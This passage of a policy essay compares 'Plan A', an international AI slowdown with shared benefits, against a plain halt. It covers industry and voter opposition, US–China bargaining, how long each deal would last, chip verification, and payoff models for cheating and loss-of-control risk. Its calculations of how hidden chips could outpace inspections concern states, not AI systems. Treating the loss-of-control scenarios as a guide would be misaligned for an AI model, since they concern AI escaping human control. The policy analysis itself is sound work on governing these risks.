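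Industry might fight both plans about equally hard. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's LessWrong announcement guessed that Plan A would cause an initial market crash 30 to 50 percent as large as destroying the world's capacity to make advanced chips would. Plan A begins with a halt, and investors could not be sure that governments would ever lift it. Another commenter replied that investors might equally expect the halt to end early. Bayesian Investor's estimates fit the first view better, since they show a one-year pause costing shareholders almost as much as a four-year one. If companies judge a deal by its effects in the first week, benefits promised for 2033 will do little to reduce their opposition.

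The public may not value the benefits either. By 2036–37 in the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs. A dividend would then compensate people for job losses the plan itself permits, and voters who fear for their work might prefer a plan that doesn't automate it. A defender of Plan A conceded in another discussion that a shutdown would appeal more to people who dislike technology in general. In the data center votes of November 2026, strict local limits won easily without any added benefit, which supports that view.

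Many people might never hear about the dividend. Mowshowitz predicted that five points would survive in public discussion of Plan A, and the dividend is not among them: slowing AI, dealing with China, monitoring computing power, being able to destroy one another's chips, and change that is still very fast. Canadians who didn't notice their carbon rebates could at least have found them in their bank accounts, but Plan A's dividend would not exist until years after Congress or the Senate had voted.

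Supporters of a halt (Plan S) also say that it is less demanding than Plan A. A halt has one simple rule, which is that nobody trains stronger AI until there is broad agreement that doing so is safe. Plan A needs regulators to keep deciding which new methods are acceptable. Supporters of Plan S argue that governments have managed simple prohibitions before, as with human cloning. That comparison is limited because nobody expected to earn trillions of dollars from human cloning.

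The scenario shows how difficult the decisions could be. In 2031 a Chinese company finds a way for AI to learn continually after release. Chinese regulators think the method is safe and American ones don't. The two presidents threaten each other and shout until China agrees to a joint ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that agreements exist to replace such bargaining and that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. Governments might refuse to sign without one. One of Plan A's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to add and would welcome a better proposal.

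A halt has fewer such disputes while it lasts, but somebody must eventually decide when to end it. MIRI's treaty gives that power to an international body, which would have to make many of the judgments that Plan A requires once it started approving new systems. Both plans also require governments to locate the chips and allow inspections early on. One advocate of a halt argued from this that governments able to carry out Plan A would be only two or three steps away from one. But those steps take away the growth, and a government might accept inspections because it expects the growth to continue.

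Nate Soares, of MIRI, prefers Plan S and doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people and AI systems researching safety together would probably settle on wrong answers. But Soares thinks attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop altogether. If so, the broad Plan A could lead to the narrow Plan S.

### Bargaining between the United States and China

The main obstacle may be what the American and Chinese governments would exchange, more than the benefits for voters. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that a shared danger doesn't settle how two rivals divide power. Plan A gives China access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. China would like those terms, and Washington would probably reject them for the same reason. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead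 as containment.

This is the case in the last row of the table of invented values, where the leader loses more from sharing research than it can spare. By Plan A's reasoning, the leader would gain much more than the 2 points assumed there if it avoids losing control of AI. Plan A also treats openness as valuable in itself, because outside researchers could then check how companies train their models. But its list of changes that might make the plan politically easier includes "filtered transparency", in which companies publish less.

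Some critics doubt that China would want any such deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in robots, batteries and electricity generation. A government that doesn't expect to lose might not accept intrusive inspections. One Plan A author granted that this would weaken the argument about China, but added that a narrowing lead would give the United States more reason to want a deal.

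Other countries would bargain too. Alexander describes the benefits for them as a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary. Friedman disagrees, since Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all supply essential parts of the chip industry and could demand security guarantees or exemptions in return for their cooperation. Canada and Mongolia would also have to agree to host data centers, since the plan would place Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where each power could destroy the other's data centers without attacking the other's territory.

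Kokotajlo and his coauthors think Plan A is unlikely to happen. Friedman reports that their individual estimates in the scenario range from 3 to 15 percent. The summary of Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours gives 5 to 20 percent for Plan A "or something like it", and this broader wording may explain part of the difference. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate by early August. He told its podcast that a petition by more than 1,000 AI company employees for the power to slow development was very encouraging.

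Those odds don't show that the benefits hurt the plan, because the authors have not published comparable odds for a plain halt. But they can be used to estimate how likely governments would have to be to adopt a halt for it to do as well as Plan A. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if governments adopt Plan A. If adoption has a 10 percent chance, the chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid that catastrophe is 8.5 percent. A halt that was 95 percent safe would do about as well if governments had a 9 percent chance of adopting it. A small difference in political feasibility would therefore offset a fairly large difference in safety.

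### How long each plan would last

Plan A's supporters worry most that a halt would collapse or weaken over time. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, thinks an international slowdown has a 35 to 40 percent chance of declining within five years. About half of that is the chance of outright collapse, and the rest is the chance that the deal survives in name but loses much of its effect. Friedman cites the project's estimate of roughly 48 percent within ten years. If both numbers describe the same deal, most of the risk falls in the first five years, and a deal that held up through them would have only a 13 to 20 percent chance of declining in the next five.

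Alexander gives two precedents. Russia stopped participating in New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty, in 2023 over the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted only a few years before the United States left. Both show that arms control is vulnerable to disputes over other subjects. The Iran deal also tied a restriction to benefits, with Iran limiting its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. This did not save the deal, because a new American president could bring the sanctions back.

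Lifland argues that a deal that might end at any time should produce something useful while it lasts. If it collapsed after three years, researchers under Plan A would have spent that time working on safety with better AI, while those under Plan S would have gained three years of thinking without better AI. Lifland also suspects that a halt would be more likely to collapse, since stronger AI could help governments monitor the deal, but is not confident because AI progress could destabilize the deal in other ways.

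Supporters of a halt answer that Plan A would make the deal's collapse more dangerous. Companies would keep building data centers throughout the deal, and Kokotajlo says a race restarted after a collapse might have ten or a hundred times as much computing power. Plan A tries to solve this by letting each country destroy the other's newer chips if the deal fails. But nobody has a signal that a rival is about to build superintelligence that is as clear as a radar warning of a nuclear launch. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that governments would therefore fear that the other side might destroy their data centers for some unrelated reason.

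A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement would instead dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, along with the machines those factories need. If the deal then collapsed, rebuilding would take an estimated 10 to 20 years, leaving time to negotiate another. Chips and factories are also easier to police than ideas. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a country with 100,000 hidden chips would have a much larger advantage if the world had given up the rest.

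One compromise would restrict the number of chips but allow research to continue. Its supporters think this could gain 15 to 30 years. Kokotajlo considers the compromise a serious competitor to Plan A. It has fewer parts than Plan A and would leave countries with fewer gains to share.

### How long governments could verify a pause

Alexander reports that the project thinks inspectors could account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. It expects that a secret program using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous level.

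That depends on the share of chips that are hidden and how fast algorithms improve. The hidden chips are one sixty-seventh of the total. If better algorithms multiply what a chip can do by g each year, the hidden chips will match what the whole stock could do at the start after roughly ln(67)/ln(g) years.

| Yearly improvement from algorithms | Years until the hidden chips catch up |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.8 |
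| 2 times | 6.1 |
| 1.5 times | 10.4 |

The research group Epoch AI found that algorithms for language models improved almost threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a deal that limited only chips might become unverifiable within four years, so the decade in Plan A requires governments to slow research as well. Plan A's supporters expect regulation of large experiments to achieve much of that slowdown. The commenter who wanted to dismantle chip factories doubts that regulators could slow research by more than half, which would extend the four years to about eight. This calculation is crude because it assumes that the secret program learns every new method and ignores the fact that hidden chips wear out.

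Inspections are not ready. Friedman notes that the project's own assessment lists essential systems that do not exist yet, though in the scenario they are working worldwide within about three years. According to the 80,000 Hours summary, the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, adding 1 percent or less to the price of each new data center.

Shared benefits can help with enforcement if governments can withhold them. Suppose cheating secretly would bring a country a gain G, getting caught would cost it L, and inspectors would catch it with probability d. It does better by complying when

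d × L ≥ (1 − d) × G.

If the gain from undetected cheating (G) is 30 and the loss from getting caught (L) is 10, inspectors would need a 75 percent chance of catching a cheater. If a country would also lose 20 points of shared benefits when caught, 50 percent is enough. But some benefits raise G. A country that receives chips and advanced models could use them to do more in secret, as India did with its reactor. Income, medicine and access to AI that runs in someone else's data center are safer to share, because they are easy to cut off and hard to turn into a rival program.

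### When a pause serves the leader's interest

Shared benefits also change what a government must believe before it agrees. In a hypothetical race between two countries, winning is worth 100 points, losing is worth nothing, and a deal to share the outcome is worth 50 to each. The leader has an 80 percent chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, and c is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing. Racing is worth 80 × (1 − c) points to the leader, so the leader prefers the deal only if c is above 37.5 percent. The follower has only a 20 percent chance of winning, so it prefers the deal whatever c is.

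Now suppose the deal includes fast growth, which raises its value to 70, but also carries Kokotajlo's 15 percent chance of catastrophe. It is then worth 59.5 points, and the leader accepts when c is above about 26 percent. Without the growth, a deal with the same danger would be worth 42.5, and the leader would accept only when c is above 47 percent. In this example the benefits outweigh the added danger for the leader, although a large enough danger or a small enough benefit would reverse that.

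Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not under current conditions. A president who agreed would accept either Plan A or a halt, so the choice between them matters most for a president who puts the risk at around 30 percent and would sign Plan A but refuse a halt. A president who expected the promised growth to happen anyway, without much danger, would refuse both.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that in two-player models of the AI race, each country gains power by building a system slightly stronger than would be best for both. Fear of AI leads them to agree on a lower limit, but each still gains by exceeding it. Another participant replied that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when they could gain by breaking them. An agreement would depend less on countries keeping their word if it included inspections and benefits that cheaters would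 lose.

### Starting with a smaller deal

Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, such as notifying a rival about large data centers, testing for a few catastrophic abilities, keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches, and installing crisis hotlines. The list also includes relaxing American export controls in return for China's compliance. This is small-scale issue linkage, and the United States could reverse the concession by stopping the sales. Plan A would be a distant possible endpoint.

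Kokotajlo has moved in a similar direction. In the scenario, nothing important happens until the United States and China make a deal, and he told Lawfare that this may have been a mistake. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, because China is more likely to join a system that already works and there is plenty of domestic demand for regulation whatever China does. Chinese developers also build on American progress, so slowing that progress would slow them too.

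That order would put the domestic votes before the international bargain. Leicht doubts that a US halt would lead to an enforceable treaty. Any treaty would also need approval from the Senate, where earlier arms agreements required side payments. Domestic rules would also use up one of the concessions the United States could offer. If American companies had already slowed down, China would gain less by signing, and Washington would have to offer something else, such as chips or trade, in exchange for inspections.
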